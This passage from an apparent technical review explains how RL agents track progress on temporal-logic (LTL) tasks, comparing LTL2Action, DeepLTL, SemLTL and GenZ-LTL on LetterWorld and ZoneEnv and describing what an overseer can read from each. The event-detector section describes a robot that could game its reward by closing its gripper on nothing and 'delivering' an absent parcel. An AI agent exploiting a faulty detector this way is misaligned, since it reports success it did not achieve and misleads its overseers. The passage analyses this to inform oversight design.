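In Kuo and colleagues' Symbol test, the agent has to produce a sequence of 15 symbols that satisfies the formula. Most random formulas are too easy to be informative, so they discarded any formula that more than 0.0001% of sequences satisfy. After training on 10,000 formulas, the agent satisfied 97% of those formulas, 90% of new ones of similar length, and 39% of new ones about twice as long. Removing the recurrent connections reduced success on the training formulas to 1%. The agent has no access to the automaton that determines its rewards, so it has to learn to track its progress in its internal vectors.

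An overseer can't tell from those vectors which sub-goals the agent treats as complete. The overseer could progress the formula in a separate program, but the agent might be acting on a different view of what remains.

### The Taskable MDP

LTL2Action moves the record of progress out of the network and into the agent's input. At the start of each episode, a program draws a task φ from a finite but possibly enormous set of formulas Φ, using a probability distribution τ. The environment is a Markov decision process (MDP) without a reward function. It has a set of states S, transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a) and a distribution μ over starting states. Vaezipoor and colleagues turn it into what they call a Taskable MDP, which has the same actions and discount factor but differs as follows:

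- **States.** A state is a pair ⟨s, φ⟩ of an environment state and a remaining formula. The formula comes from cl(Φ), the progression closure of Φ, which contains every formula in Φ and every formula that progression can produce from them.
- **Start.** An episode starts in ⟨s, φ⟩ with probability μ(s) · τ(φ).
- **Transitions.** Action a leads from ⟨s, φ⟩ to ⟨s′, φ′⟩ with probability p(s′ | s, a) if φ′ = prog(L(s, a), φ). For any other φ′, the probability is 0.
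- **Reward.** The agent receives 1 if prog(L(s, a), φ) is true, −1 if it is false, and 0 otherwise.
- **End.** The episode ends when the formula becomes true or false, or when the environment reaches a terminal state.

A robot halfway down the corridor is now in a different state when its remaining formula is (¬h U d) ∧ (¬d U p) than when it is ¬h U d. A policy without memory can therefore send the robot to the shelf in the first case and to the door in the second.

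The reward of −1 for breaking a rule is a change from LPOPL, which gives 0 both for breaking a rule and for running out of time. Under LPOPL's rewards, a robot that cannot deliver has no reason to stay out of the hazard. In the Taskable MDP, it gets a higher reward by waiting until the episode ends than by entering the hazard.

### Why more memory would not help

The main theorem of LTL2Action is that the best policy of the form π(a | s, φ), which uses only the current state s and the remaining formula φ, achieves the same expected discounted return as the best policy that can use the whole history of states and actions.

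The first step of the proof is to show that the Taskable MDP gives the same rewards as the original task, which follows from the correctness of progression.

A policy with access to the history can imitate any policy that uses only the current pair, because the history determines the remaining formula. The best history-based policy is therefore at least as good as the best pair-based policy.

For the other direction, suppose the agent runs the best history-based policy in the Taskable MDP. It produces the same traces with the same probabilities, so it earns the same return. In the Taskable MDP, the next state and the reward depend only on the current pair and the action. In any such process, by a standard result, some policy without memory does at least as well as every policy with memory. The best policies of the two kinds therefore earn the same return.

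Two histories that end in the same pair leave the robot with the same prospects, so it gains nothing by treating them differently.

Toro Icarte and colleagues proved a version of this result for a single co-safe task in the appendix to their 2018 paper. The 2021 theorem covers a distribution of tasks and adds the penalty for failure.

Under the theorem, the rewards match exactly only if the program recognizes every formula equivalent to true or false. If the program only simplifies formulas, the agent may receive its reward or penalty late or not at all.

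"Optimal" also refers to discounted return, which is different from the probability of completing the task. Vaezipoor and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.94 in one of their experiments. Suppose success earns 1 and the hazard earns −1, and that one route takes 10 steps and succeeds 90% of the time but otherwise ends in the hazard, while another takes 20 steps and always succeeds. If the discount applies at each step, the fast route is worth 0.8 × 0.94¹⁰ ≈ 0.43 and the safe one 0.94²⁰ ≈ 0.29, so the optimal agent takes the fast route.

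The theorem guarantees that a good memoryless policy exists, but not that training will find one. Vaezipoor and colleagues argue that their problem is easier in theory than a recurrent agent's, because an MDP can be solved in time polynomial in its size, while planning with a partly hidden state is undecidable in general. However, the size of a Taskable MDP includes the number of formulas, which exceeds 10³⁹ in one of their experiments. No program can visit that many states, so the agent has to generalize from a small sample.

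### The locking doors

An agent can be given only the next sub-goal instead of the whole remaining formula. There are far fewer sub-goals than formulas, and the agent can reuse what it learns about each one. However, such an agent is myopic, meaning that it pursues the next sub-goal without regard to those that follow. Vaezipoor and colleagues use a small example to show how this can fail.

An agent stands outside two rooms. One contains a blue square and a red square, and the other a blue square and a green square. The door locks behind the agent, so it can visit only one room. The task is equally likely to be F(blue ∧ F red), "go to blue, then red", or F(blue ∧ F green), "go to blue, then green".

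The myopic agent receives the same instruction in both cases, which is to reach a blue square. It therefore has to choose a room without knowing which color comes next. Suppose it enters the room with the red square with probability q. It then succeeds with probability q if the task ends in red and 1 − q if it ends in green, so its overall chance of success is

½q + ½(1 − q) = ½

Training cannot improve on this, because q cancels out. An agent that sees the whole formula can choose the right room every time. In the experiment, the myopic agent completed half of the tasks, while LTL2Action reached the maximum reward.

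When the myopic agent picks the wrong room, it still reaches blue. The record then has one open sub-goal, F red or F green, which the agent can no longer achieve because the door is locked.

The problem is ignoring later sub-goals, which an agent can avoid even when it divides a task into sub-goals. For example, *Generalizing LTL Instructions via Future Dependent Options* (2022) trains a policy for each sub-goal that also takes the later sub-goals as input.

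### From formula to action

At each step, LTL2Action's event detectors produce a label, a program uses the label to progress the formula, and Spot simplifies the result. None of this involves learning. The agent has three trainable parts: an environment module that turns the observation into a vector, an LTL module that turns the formula into a vector, and an RL module that uses both vectors to choose an action. Because progression happens outside the network, an overseer can log the exact formula the agent received.

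The LTL module has to work for formulas of many shapes. One option is to read the formula as a string of symbols using a recurrent network, and Vaezipoor and colleagues test two networks of this type, a GRU and an LSTM. Their preferred option is a graph neural network, which works on the syntax tree. For ¬h U d, the tree has U at the root, with ¬ and d as its children and h below ¬. Each node v starts with a vector x_v(0) that identifies its symbol. The network then updates all the nodes in rounds:

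x_v(t + 1) = tanh( Σ_r Σ_u W_r [x_u(t), x_u(0)] / |N_r(v)| )

Here N_r(v) is the set of nodes with an edge of type r into v, the inner sum runs over the nodes u in that set, and W_r is a matrix of learned weights for that type. The square brackets join the two vectors end to end. There are four types of edge: from a node to itself, from the child of a one-place operator such as ¬, and from the left and right children of a two-place operator such as U. Separate types for left and right children let the network distinguish ¬h U d from d U ¬h.

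Information moves up the tree one edge per round. In the first round, the root of ¬h U d receives information from ¬ and d. In the second, information about h reaches the root through ¬. After eight rounds, the agent uses the root's vector as its summary of the formula.

The summary therefore omits anything more than eight edges below the root. In a formula such as ¬a U (k ∧ (¬b U (j ∧ …))), each stage lies two edges deeper than the one before, so at the start of a six-stage task the agent can see only the first four stages. Vaezipoor and colleagues noticed this limit but found that it didn't seem to cause problems. They point out that progression usually shortens the formula as the agent works, and that the parts that matter soonest tend to be near the root. The agent could still go wrong if an early choice, such as which room to enter, depended on the fifth stage.

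The RL module learns by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that adjusts the policy toward actions that turn out better than expected and limits how much each update can change it. Vaezipoor and colleagues say other reinforcement learning algorithms could replace PPO.

At first, the agent doesn't know what the symbols in the formula mean, and it has to learn this while learning to move around. To separate the two problems, Vaezipoor and colleagues pretrain the LTL module in LTLBootcamp, a setting with only one state and no physical environment. Each action makes one proposition true, and the agent has to progress a random formula to true in as few steps as possible. For the parcel task, it could choose p, l and d in that order and finish in three steps. They then transfer the module to the real environment, where the rest of the agent starts from scratch. Pretraining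 sped up learning with both the GRU and the graph network, and one pretrained module can be used in several environments if the tasks stay the same.

### The LetterWorld experiments

The original experiments date from 2021, and later agents have achieved better results. The experiments are still useful because they separate the effect of progression from the effects of the network and of foresight.

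LetterWorld is a 7 × 7 grid in which 24 squares carry letters, with each of 12 letters appearing twice. The agent moves one square at a time and has 75 steps to complete a task. Vaezipoor and colleagues generated two kinds of random task:

- **Partially ordered tasks** require several sequences of letters, which the agent can work on in parallel. In training, there were one to four sequences with one to five stages each, which allows more than 5 × 10³⁹ tasks.
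- **Avoidance tasks** also prohibit certain letters at each stage. For example, ¬a U (k ∧ (¬b U j)) means "avoid a until you reach k, then avoid b until you reach j". Training used one or two such sequences with up to three stages each, which allows more than 970 million tasks.

Because there were so many possible tasks, most of the test tasks were new to the agents. Vaezipoor and colleagues also tested the agents on larger tasks than any in training. The larger avoidance tasks had either one sequence of six stages or three sequences of two stages.

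They compared their agents with two main alternatives. The first was a recurrent agent, inspired by Kuo and colleagues, that saw the original formula throughout and had to remember its own progress. The second was a myopic agent. For each proposition, it learned whether making it true would advance the formula, have no effect, or make the formula impossible to satisfy. The table shows the average total reward on avoidance tasks, over 30 training runs with 100 test episodes each:

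| Agent | Same sizes as in training | Longer sequences | More sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network with progression, pretrained | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Graph network with progression | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.57 |
| GRU with progression | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Recurrent GRU agent without progression | 0.32 | −0.03 | −0.35 |
| Myopic agent, preprint | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Myopic agent, published version | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.58 |

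A completed task earns 1, a broken rule −1 and a timeout 0, so these averages are not success rates but the share of tasks completed minus the share in which the agent broke a rule. An average of 0.57 could mean that the agent completed 57% of its tasks and ran out of time on the rest, or that it completed about 79% and broke a rule in the others. The recurrent agent's −0.35 means that it broke a rule more often than it completed the task.

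The clearest evidence for progression comes from comparing the two GRU agents. Both use the same kind of network to read the formula, but the one that receives the remaining formula scores 0.97 and the one that has to remember its progress scores 0.32. The comparison is weaker evidence against the method of Kuo and colleagues, because the recurrent agent doesn't build its network from the syntax tree as theirs does. Its training also sends error signals back through only the last four steps, which could make it hard to learn what to remember over a long episode, though Vaezipoor and colleagues report that using more steps did not help.

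The graph network makes little difference on tasks of familiar size, but it does much better than the GRU on longer sequences, scoring 0.98 compared with 0.40. With more sequences in parallel, the GRU does better.

The myopic agent's results changed between the preprint and the published version. On tasks of familiar size, it scores 0.82 in the preprint and 0.88 in the published version, and the conference poster by Vaezipoor and colleagues also reports 0.88. The change matters more on tasks with more sequences. In the preprint, the graph network clearly leads the myopic agent on these tasks, 0.57 to 0.32, but in the published version the myopic agent scores 0.58 and the graph network no longer leads.

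A likely reason is that the two kinds of larger task differ in how soon they come to resemble training tasks. When the agent has completed three stages of a six-stage sequence, the remaining formula has three stages, like many it saw in training. A task with three parallel sequences keeps all three until the agent finishes one of them. Until then, the agent has to avoid three letters at once, while training never required it to avoid more than two. The myopic agent's input has the same form however many sequences there are. Vaezipoor and colleagues thought it reasonable to expect a myopic agent to generalize better, but wrote that they did not observe this. The published scores for parallel sequences do not settle whether it does.

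On partially ordered tasks, no finite run can violate the formula, so the average reward equals the success rate. In the preprint, the graph network and the myopic agent both complete nearly every task of familiar size, while the recurrent agent completes 87%. Foresight helps only with speed here, as the graph network's discounted return is 0.47 and the myopic agent's is 0.40, and a delay of two or three steps per task would explain that gap.

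### ZoneEnv

In a grid, the agent chooses from only a few moves and either stands on a letter or doesn't. ZoneEnv instead tests the method with continuous movement. A simulated robot steers and accelerates on a walled plane with eight colored circles, two of each color, which it senses with lidar. The robot and the circles start in random positions, and an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps. The robot has to visit circles of certain colors in order and avoid others.

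The ZoneEnv tasks are much smaller than those in LetterWorld, each a single sequence of one or two stages. On longer tasks, the robot received rewards too rarely to learn from them. Vaezipoor and colleagues treated this problem as outside the focus of their work, but intermediate rewards are one way to address it. The graph-network agents completed almost all of the short tasks, with or without pretraining, while the myopic agent often ran out of time. These results show that the method can work with continuous control, but not whether it can handle long instructions in that setting.

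### The event detectors

Vaezipoor and colleagues state that their approach assumes accurate event detectors. They leave open whether an agent could learn the detectors and how it should act if they are noisy. The assumption is easy to meet in both test environments because the simulator tracks the agent's exact position.

On a physical robot, a labelling error would affect training as well as the record, because the same labels determine the agent's input and its reward. The detector described earlier reports the parcel as collected whenever the gripper closes. If the delivery detector checks only the robot's position, the robot can close its gripper on nothing, sign the log, go to the door, and earn the full reward. This is quicker than fetching the parcel, so training would teach the robot to do it every time.

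## How do newer agents keep track of larger or unending tasks?

LTL2Action rewards the agent when the remaining formula becomes true, but the formulas for many useful instructions never do. Newer agents handle such tasks by tracking the state of a Büchi automaton, a finite-state machine that accepts or rejects infinite traces. These agents differ in how much of the remaining task they receive as input, and researchers disagree about how much they need.

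### Duties that never end

The earlier task "go to red, then green, and never touch blue" is written F(red ∧ F green) ∧ G ¬blue. The ban on blue still applies after both visits, so the remaining formula can become false but never true. The agent can therefore receive the penalty of −1 but never the reward of 1. Its best possible return is 0, which it also gets by standing still, so training does not favor visiting red or green.

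The record itself still works here, because an overseer can watch the two visits drop out of the formula while the ban stays. For "visit red infinitely often", GF r, the record is no help either. The rules give

prog(σ, GF r) = prog(σ, F r) ∧ GF r

If the label contains r, the first part becomes true. If it doesn't, the first part is F r, which is redundant because GF r implies it. In both cases the whole formula simplifies to GF r, so it stays the same however many visits the robot makes. FG y, "at some point reach yellow and stay there forever", also stays the same whatever the robot does.

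Progression is correct in these cases. The remaining formula keeps only the requirements on future steps, and however many visits the robot has made, it still has infinitely many left to make.

One way to handle an unending task is to replace it with one that can be completed. "Until" can make a ban expire, as described earlier, and a recurring duty can become a fixed number of visits. The obvious formula for three visits to red, F(r ∧ X F(r ∧ X F r)), is also satisfied by a robot that stands on red for three steps. To make the robot leave red between visits, the formula has to be F(r ∧ F(¬r ∧ F(r ∧ F(¬r ∧ F r)))).

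Another option is to evaluate the formula on finite traces, as LTLf does. This works for bans but not for recurring duties. At the last step of a run, "eventually red" can only mean "red now", so GF r is true of a finished run exactly when the robot is on red at the last step. A robot that visits red a thousand times therefore fails if it ends one square away, even though a robot that first reaches red at the last step succeeds. FG r has the same meaning on finite traces, so the two formulas no longer distinguish visiting red repeatedly from staying on it.

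### Counting visits with a Büchi automaton

A Büchi automaton represents the original task but uses a different test for success. It reads one label at a time and accepts an infinite trace if at least one of its possible runs on that trace visits accepting states infinitely often. Every LTL formula has a Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the traces satisfying it. The automaton for GF r needs only two states. It enters the accepting state on every label that contains r and the other state on every label that doesn't. For a co-safe task, the automaton reaches an accepting state and stays there forever.

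The agent can now earn a reward of 1 for each visit to an accepting state. An overseer can count these visits to see how the patrol has gone so far, but no finite count can establish whether the robot satisfies GF r.

Tasks like FG y need another mechanism, because no label can show that the robot will stay in yellow forever. The newer agents use limit-deterministic Büchi automata, in which the agent can jump, changing the automaton's state without reading a label. For F r ∧ FG y, once a label contains r, only FG y remains. The agent can then jump to a state for G y, which is accepting as long as every label contains y. By jumping, the agent commits to staying in yellow from then on.

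When a run fails after a jump, the task may still be achievable. If the robot leaves yellow one step after the jump, G y becomes false and this run of the automaton can never succeed, but the robot could still satisfy the task FG y by returning to yellow and staying there. An overseer therefore needs the formula from before the jump to tell whether the task has failed, since the automaton state shows only that the agent broke its commitment.

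As with LTL2Action, discounting can lead the agent to accept more risk for speed. *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) adapts an example in which an agent chooses between two actions. The safe action leads to an endless cycle that visits an accepting state on every second step. The risky action leads, with probability 0.99, to an endless cycle that visits one on every step, and otherwise to a dead end. Their discounted returns are 1/(1 − γ²) and 0.99/(1 − γ), or about 8.6 and 16.5 for γ = 0.94. The agent therefore accepts a 1% chance of permanent failure in exchange for more frequent visits to accepting states.

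A variant called eventual discounting applies γ once per accepting visit instead of once per step, which makes the safe action the better one. Jackermeier and Abate still use ordinary discounting in their experiments because they want agents that finish quickly. Abate and colleagues also use ordinary discounting because they found that it gives a better training signal.

### DeepLTL and sequences of labels

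An agent that has to follow new formulas can't use the automaton state directly, because state 3 of one automaton has nothing to do with state 3 of another. DeepLTL instead describes a state by the ways of succeeding from it. For each new task, a program builds the whole automaton and searches for every path from the current state to a loop that contains an accepting state. It turns each path into a sequence

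((A₁⁺, A₁⁻), (A₂⁺, A₂⁻), …)

where Aᵢ⁺ contains the labels that move the automaton to the next state on the path, and Aᵢ⁻ contains the labels that move it to any other state.

In the parcel task, suppose that at most one proposition is true at each step. The path that starts with the parcel then gives this sequence:

1. Reach {p} and avoid {l}, {d} and {h}.
2. Reach {l} and avoid {d} and {h}.
3. Reach {d} and avoid {h}.

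A second sequence starts with signing the log. Doing so would be progress, but the first step above rules it out because it would take the automaton off the chosen path. Jackermeier and Abate found that avoiding every such label can be too restrictive. Their program keeps a label in the avoid set only if, by the agent's estimates, the state it leads to is worse than the planned path by at least a threshold λ. Early delivery stays in the set, while signing the log is normally removed.

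During training, the agent practices random sequences of sub-goals and never sees a formula. It starts with single sub-goals and moves on to longer sequences as it improves. The agent gets a reward of 1 for completing a sequence. If it produces a label in the current avoid set, it gets −1 and the episode ends. For an unending task, the program repeats the loop a fixed number of times to make the sequence finite.

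The agent also learns to estimate the value of following a given sequence from a given position. At test time, the program picks the sequence with the highest value, and the agent follows it until the automaton changes state. This lets the agent account for danger when it plans. For example, if the task is to reach green or yellow without touching blue, and green lies behind a blue zone, the sequence that leads to yellow should have the higher value.

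Jackermeier and Abate tested DeepLTL on 16 finite tasks in three environments. Its success rates ranged from 86% to 100%, compared with 7% to 100% for LTL2Action. They also compared it with GCRL-LTL, an earlier agent that plans over the automaton but learns to reach each proposition separately. On one recurring task in LetterWorld, DeepLTL completed about 18 cycles per episode and GCRL-LTL about 7.

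An overseer can read the chosen sequence as a plan. In the parcel task, the remaining formula doesn't specify the order, but the sequence shows that the robot plans to fetch the parcel first. However, the program may choose a different sequence whenever the automaton state changes, and one sequence doesn't list everything the task allows. The overseer needs the automaton itself to see all the options, and its states are usually labelled only with numbers.

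The sets of labels also become hard to read when several propositions can be true at once. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) replaces each set with a minimal Boolean formula. With four propositions a, b, c and d, the set containing {a}, {a, b}, {a, d} and {a, b, d} becomes a ∧ ¬c. An attention mechanism lets the agent take later sub-goals into account when it interprets the current one.

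These formulas are easier for a person to check, but they depend on a list of the labels that can occur in the environment. The program may make a formula true or false for any label not on the list. If the designer assumes that the robot never collects the parcel and enters the hazard at the same step, the condition for progress may shrink to p, which the label {p, h} also satisfies. The automaton would still handle that label correctly, but an overseer who relied on the short formula would wrongly count it as progress.

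Both methods have to list the paths through the automaton, which limits the tasks they can handle. If a robot has to collect ten items in any order, for example, each possible order is a separate path. Abate and colleagues calculate that for an automaton with n states, the number of paths approaches 2.7 times n! in the worst case.

### SemLTL and the breakpoint formula

SemLTL, the method of Abate and colleagues, avoids this search by building automaton states on demand. Each state contains the formula that remains to be satisfied, which they call the main formula. For recurring tasks, they add a breakpoint formula, which tracks the current round. For GF r, the breakpoint formula is F r. When it becomes true, the automaton visits an accepting state and the breakpoint formula resets to F r.

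Abate and colleagues give the example F r ∧ GF(y ∧ X y), "visit red once, and be in yellow for two steps in a row, infinitely often". One possible run looks like this:

| Label or jump | Main formula | Breakpoint formula |
|---|---|---|
| start | F r ∧ GF(y ∧ X y) | none |
| {r} | GF(y ∧ X y) | none |
| jump | GF(y ∧ X y) | F(y ∧ X y) |
| {y} | GF(y ∧ X y) | y ∨ F(y ∧ X y) |
| {} | GF(y ∧ X y) | F(y ∧ X y) |
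| {y} | GF(y ∧ X y) | y ∨ F(y ∧ X y) |
| {y} | GF(y ∧ X y) | true, then reset |

After a single yellow step, the breakpoint formula is y ∨ F(y ∧ X y). If the next step is also yellow, the round is complete. Otherwise, the robot needs two new consecutive yellow steps. An overseer can read the permanent duty in one column and the progress of the current round in the other. Neither column shows the number of completed rounds, because each reset returns the automaton to the same state, so the record needs a separate count of resets.

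A program converts these formulas into a list of numbers for the agent's network. Some of the numbers estimate how much each possible label would advance or damage the task. Others, which Abate and colleagues call propositional attention, indicate what will matter after the next sub-goal. For a pair of propositions p and q, the program progresses the formula through {p} and finds labels that would satisfy the result if they were repeated forever. Each attention number is the share of those labels that contain q. In the task F(parcel ∧ F hammer), every label found after progressing through {parcel} contains "hammer", so the agent learns before it gets the parcel that the hammer will matter afterwards.

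This gives the agent only limited foresight. For example, F(p ∧ F(l ∧ F d)) means "parcel, then log, then delivery", and F(p ∧ F(d ∧ F l)) reverses the last two. After {p}, the labels that satisfy either task when repeated are those that contain both l and d. Under Abate and colleagues' definitions, the two tasks produce the same list of numbers until the robot has the parcel. If the best way to fetch the parcel depends on which of the other two comes first, the robot has to guess. The main formulas differ, so an overseer can distinguish two tasks that look the same to the agent. With LTL2Action, by contrast, the logged formula is also the agent's input.

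### How SemLTL compares

Abate and colleagues tested SemLTL against DeepLTL and LTL2Action in LetterWorld and in a version of ZoneEnv with eight colors. Besides small tasks from earlier work, they generated larger ones that give the agent several alternative sequences and require it to complete one. In "local safety" tasks, each stage of a sequence has its own banned letter or color. In "global safety" tasks, one ban applies until the agent finishes. The large LetterWorld version has six alternatives of four stages each. The table shows average success rates:

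| Tasks | States in full automaton | States SemLTL built | LTL2Action | DeepLTL | SemLTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld, small | 9 | 4.12 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| LetterWorld, local safety | 233 | 5.38 | 0.57 | no action | 0.99 |
| LetterWorld, global safety | 1,072 | 6.77 | 0.12 | no action | 0.91 |
| ZoneEnv, local safety | 83 | 5.09 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| ZoneEnv, global safety | 1,162 | 6.73 | 0.39 | no action | 0.79 |

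"No action" means that DeepLTL did not produce an action within 600 seconds because it was still building the automaton or listing sequences. These failures reflect how long its planning takes, since it did about as well as SemLTL on tasks where it could finish planning.

On finite tasks, SemLTL has no breakpoint formula, so it and LTL2Action track the same remaining formula by progression but encode it differently for the network. LTL2Action had a correct record of what remained throughout the global-safety tasks in LetterWorld and still failed 88% of them, so a correct record is weak evidence that an agent can use it.

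Differences in training may explain part of this gap. In LetterWorld, Abate and colleagues trained LTL2Action on single sequences of up to three stages, after finding that a gradual curriculum did not help it. SemLTL's curriculum also included sub-goals with several alternatives, such as "reach a or b", which may have prepared it better for tasks that offer a choice.

SemLTL built, on average, fewer than seven of the automaton's 1,072 states, because a single run passes through few of them. But a program that builds states on demand may miss a contradiction that Spot would find for the overseer before the run.

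On unending tasks, how SemLTL compares with DeepLTL depends on the type of task. The two performed about the same on large patrol tasks in LetterWorld, with 1.83 accepting visits per episode for SemLTL and 1.78 for DeepLTL. When the robot had to complete a sequence in ZoneEnv and then stay in one zone, SemLTL made about 2,500 accepting visits and DeepLTL about 900, though DeepLTL's results varied widely between training runs. LTL2Action could not attempt either type of task.

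### One sub-goal at a time

DeepLTL and SemLTL both try to give the agent some knowledge of what comes later. *One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) argues that an agent does better without that knowledge. Training can cover only short sequences of sub-goals, so a long task gives the agent input unlike anything it has practiced. An agent that receives only the current sub-goal can treat a twelve-stage task as twelve familiar tasks.

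The GenZ-LTL method also starts from a Büchi automaton. At each stage, a program gives the agent one label to reach and a set of labels to avoid. The avoid set contains only labels that take the automaton off every successful path. In the parcel task, the agent's first instruction could be "reach {p} and avoid {d} and {h}", and signing the log would not count as a violation.

GenZ-LTL makes two further changes that do not depend on hiding later sub-goals. The first simplifies what the agent observes. To carry out a single sub-goal, a robot needs to distinguish the zones it should reach from those it should avoid, but it doesn't need their colors. GenZ-LTL therefore reduces the robot's readings for all the colors to two sets, one for the target and one for everything forbidden. This works when the robot has a matching sensor for each proposition. Without this reduction, a straightforward encoding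 of the sub-goal needs n + 2ⁿ bits for n propositions, or 4,108 bits for twelve.

The second change concerns safety. DeepLTL and LTL2Action give a penalty of −1 for breaking a rule, which the agent can accept to get a reward sooner. GenZ-LTL instead treats the avoid set as a constraint. The agent learns to estimate the worst violation ahead, and training aims to maximize the reward without any violation wherever possible.

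Guo and colleagues report higher success rates for GenZ-LTL than for DeepLTL on every group of finite tasks they tested. On four longer tasks in LetterWorld, GenZ-LTL averaged 95%, DeepLTL 76% and LTL2Action 24%. On four longer tasks in ZoneEnv, they averaged 98%, 87% and 12%, respectively. The difference in safety was largest on unending tasks. In one ZoneEnv patrol, GenZ-LTL broke the standing ban in 7% of runs and DeepLTL in 39%.

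These results support the method as a whole, but they don't isolate the effect of looking ahead, because GenZ-LTL and DeepLTL also differ in what the agent observes and how it handles safety. A test with chains of up to twelve sub-goals gives better evidence for the argument about unfamiliar sequences. DeepLTL's performance fell much faster than GenZ-LTL's as the chains grew. LTL2Action, which receives the whole remaining formula, also did better than DeepLTL on chains without bans, so not every agent that looks ahead does badly on long tasks.

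In tests by Guo and colleagues, the DeepLTL agent completed 81% to 91% of the shorter tasks in LetterWorld. Four of these tasks come from Jackermeier and Abate, who reported that DeepLTL completed at least 97% of its LetterWorld tasks. One possible reason for the difference is that Guo and colleagues removed the randomness from every agent's choice of actions, while Jackermeier and Abate describe sampling actions from the policy. In a grid, an agent without randomness can repeat the same few moves until time runs out. Almost none of DeepLTL's failures on these tasks were rule violations, which fits this explanation.

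On the shorter ZoneEnv tasks, DeepLTL succeeded less often than GenZ-LTL (91% compared with 99%), but its successful runs were shorter, averaging about 220 steps compared with about 255. Knowing the next destination probably helps a robot choose which of two blue zones to visit first.

GenZ-LTL can also abandon a sub-goal. If the agent spends longer on it than the longest time it needed in training, plus a margin, the program switches to another sub-goal that the automaton allows. This helps when, for example, either of two items would satisfy the task and one is missing.

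An overseer can log the current pair, the automaton state and any sub-goals the program has abandoned. The pair is easy to read and is the only information the agent receives about its task, so the overseer can rule out any influence from later duties on the agent's behavior. The overseer has to consult the automaton to find out what remains after the current sub-goal. The program abandons a sub-goal that takes too long, which doesn't prove that the sub-goal was impossible. It reports failure when it has no sub-goals left to try, but Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the task may still have been possible, because pursuing sub-goals one by one can miss a solution.

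### The conveyor belts

Abate and colleagues designed a small test in which this weakness determines the outcome. An agent must enter one of two rooms by a one-way conveyor belt. Both rooms contain a parcel, but one also has a hammer and the other a wrench. The task is equally likely to be F(parcel ∧ F hammer) or F(parcel ∧ F wrench).

As with the locking doors described earlier, an agent that receives only the first sub-goal can't succeed more than 50% of the time. SemLTL quickly learned to choose the right room every time. When Abate and colleagues removed the propositional attention numbers, its success rate also reached only 50%.

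They did not run GenZ-LTL in this test, but the 50% limit would still apply because GenZ-LTL receives the same input for both tasks. Switching sub-goals would not help, since each task has only one sub-goal after the parcel. Guo and colleagues suggest that agents that can restart in the same environment try the possible sequences of sub-goals in turn, but here there is only one sequence. The agent needs information about why one parcel is better than the other.

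The two groups' results are compatible because their environments differ. In LetterWorld, the agent can always get from one letter to another without touching a third, and in ZoneEnv the robot can drive back the way it came. A poor choice of blue zone delays the robot but rarely makes the next sub-goal impossible. These environments favor GenZ-LTL, particularly when tasks are long and contain strict bans. The conveyor belts favor an agent with foresight because the first choice is irreversible. Foresight would also help a robot that can use up its only tube of glue on the wrong repair.

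The choice between these methods therefore depends on whether one way of completing a sub-goal can make a later sub-goal impossible. If it can't, GenZ-LTL's assumption holds. If it can and the automaton is small, DeepLTL can compare complete plans. SemLTL can handle much larger automata, but its agent may miss a conflict that depends on the order of sub-goals further ahead.

If the agent enters the wrong room, the record again lists a sub-goal as open when the agent can no longer achieve it. GenZ-LTL's timeout would eventually report a problem, but with DeepLTL and SemLTL the overseer would have to notice that the agent had stopped making progress.

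## Can partial completion be expressed as a number?

A score for partial completion could help an overseer with fifty robots, who can't read every remaining formula. It could also help an agent that might otherwise never find a reward given only at the end of a long task. Researchers have used the number of steps left in the task's automaton, a weighted version of that distance, and a quantity called trueness. All three depend only on the formula or its automaton, so they don't account for where the robot is or what obstacles it faces.

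### Counting the steps that remain

The simplest score is the length of the shortest path through the automaton from the current state to an accepting one. In the parcel task, if each label contains at most one event, the score starts at 3 and falls to 2, 1 and 0 as the robot signs the log, collects the parcel and delivers it.

If events can share a label, the distance starts at 1, because the label {p, l, d} makes all three conjuncts true at once. It stays at 1 until the delivery. The formula is the same whether or not events can share a label, so a designer can't interpret the distance without knowing which labels can occur.

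### Tasks that a robot can only partly complete

*Optimal Policy Generation for Partially Satisfiable Co-Safe LTL Specifications* (Lacerda, Parker and Hawes, 2015) considers a robot that has to check every office in a building and finds some doors closed. As with the locked shelf described earlier, the robot can no longer succeed, but the remaining formula doesn't become false. The robot should still check the other offices.

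To measure how much of the task such a robot completes, Lacerda and colleagues define a distance for each automaton state. An accepting state has distance 0. If acceptance is reachable from a state q, then

d(q) = min over successors q′ of [ d(q′) + 1/|δ(q, q′)| ]

where |δ(q, q′)| is the number of labels that lead from q to q′. Lacerda and colleagues assume that a transition is easier to bring about if more labels produce it. A state with no path to acceptance gets the total number of states as its distance.

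The parcel task has four propositions and therefore 16 possible labels. When only ¬h U d remains, the eight labels that contain d complete the task, so the distance is 1/8. When the log is also unsigned, four labels contain both l and d, so signing and delivering in one step gives a distance of 1/4. Signing first and delivering afterward would give 1/2 + 1/8, which is larger. At the start, two labels contain p, l and d, so the distance is 1/2. The shortest route always completes every remaining sub-goal in one step, even if no robot could do that.

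The progression from q to q′ is the reduction in distance, max(0, d(q) − d(q′)), if the automaton cannot return from q′ to q, and 0 otherwise. In the parcel task, signing the log first adds 1/4, and collecting and delivering the parcel add 1/8 each. Because only reductions count, a robot that signs the log and then enters the hazard keeps its 1/4.

Lacerda and colleagues use progression in a planner that has a full model of the building. The planner first maximizes the probability of completing the task. Among the policies that achieve this probability, it selects those with the highest expected progression, and among those, one with the lowest expected time. The researchers warn that maximizing progression alone could favor a policy that often gets close to completion but has no chance of reaching it.

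In the paper's example, a robot has to visit three rooms and avoid a spot where it would, for instance, block a fire exit. Each door is open with probability 0.9, and one move has a 20% chance of taking the robot to the forbidden spot. The planner takes a detour to avoid that move, so the robot succeeds if all three doors are open, which has probability 0.9³ = 0.729. If a door is closed, the robot goes on to the nearest unvisited room. The planner can calculate the probability of success because it has a model of the doors.

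Counting labels treats all sub-goals alike, although a user may care more about one room than another. In *This Time the Robot Settles for a Cost* (Lahijanian, Almagor and colleagues, 2015), users instead assign costs to propositions, and these determine how costly a violation of the task is.

### Trueness

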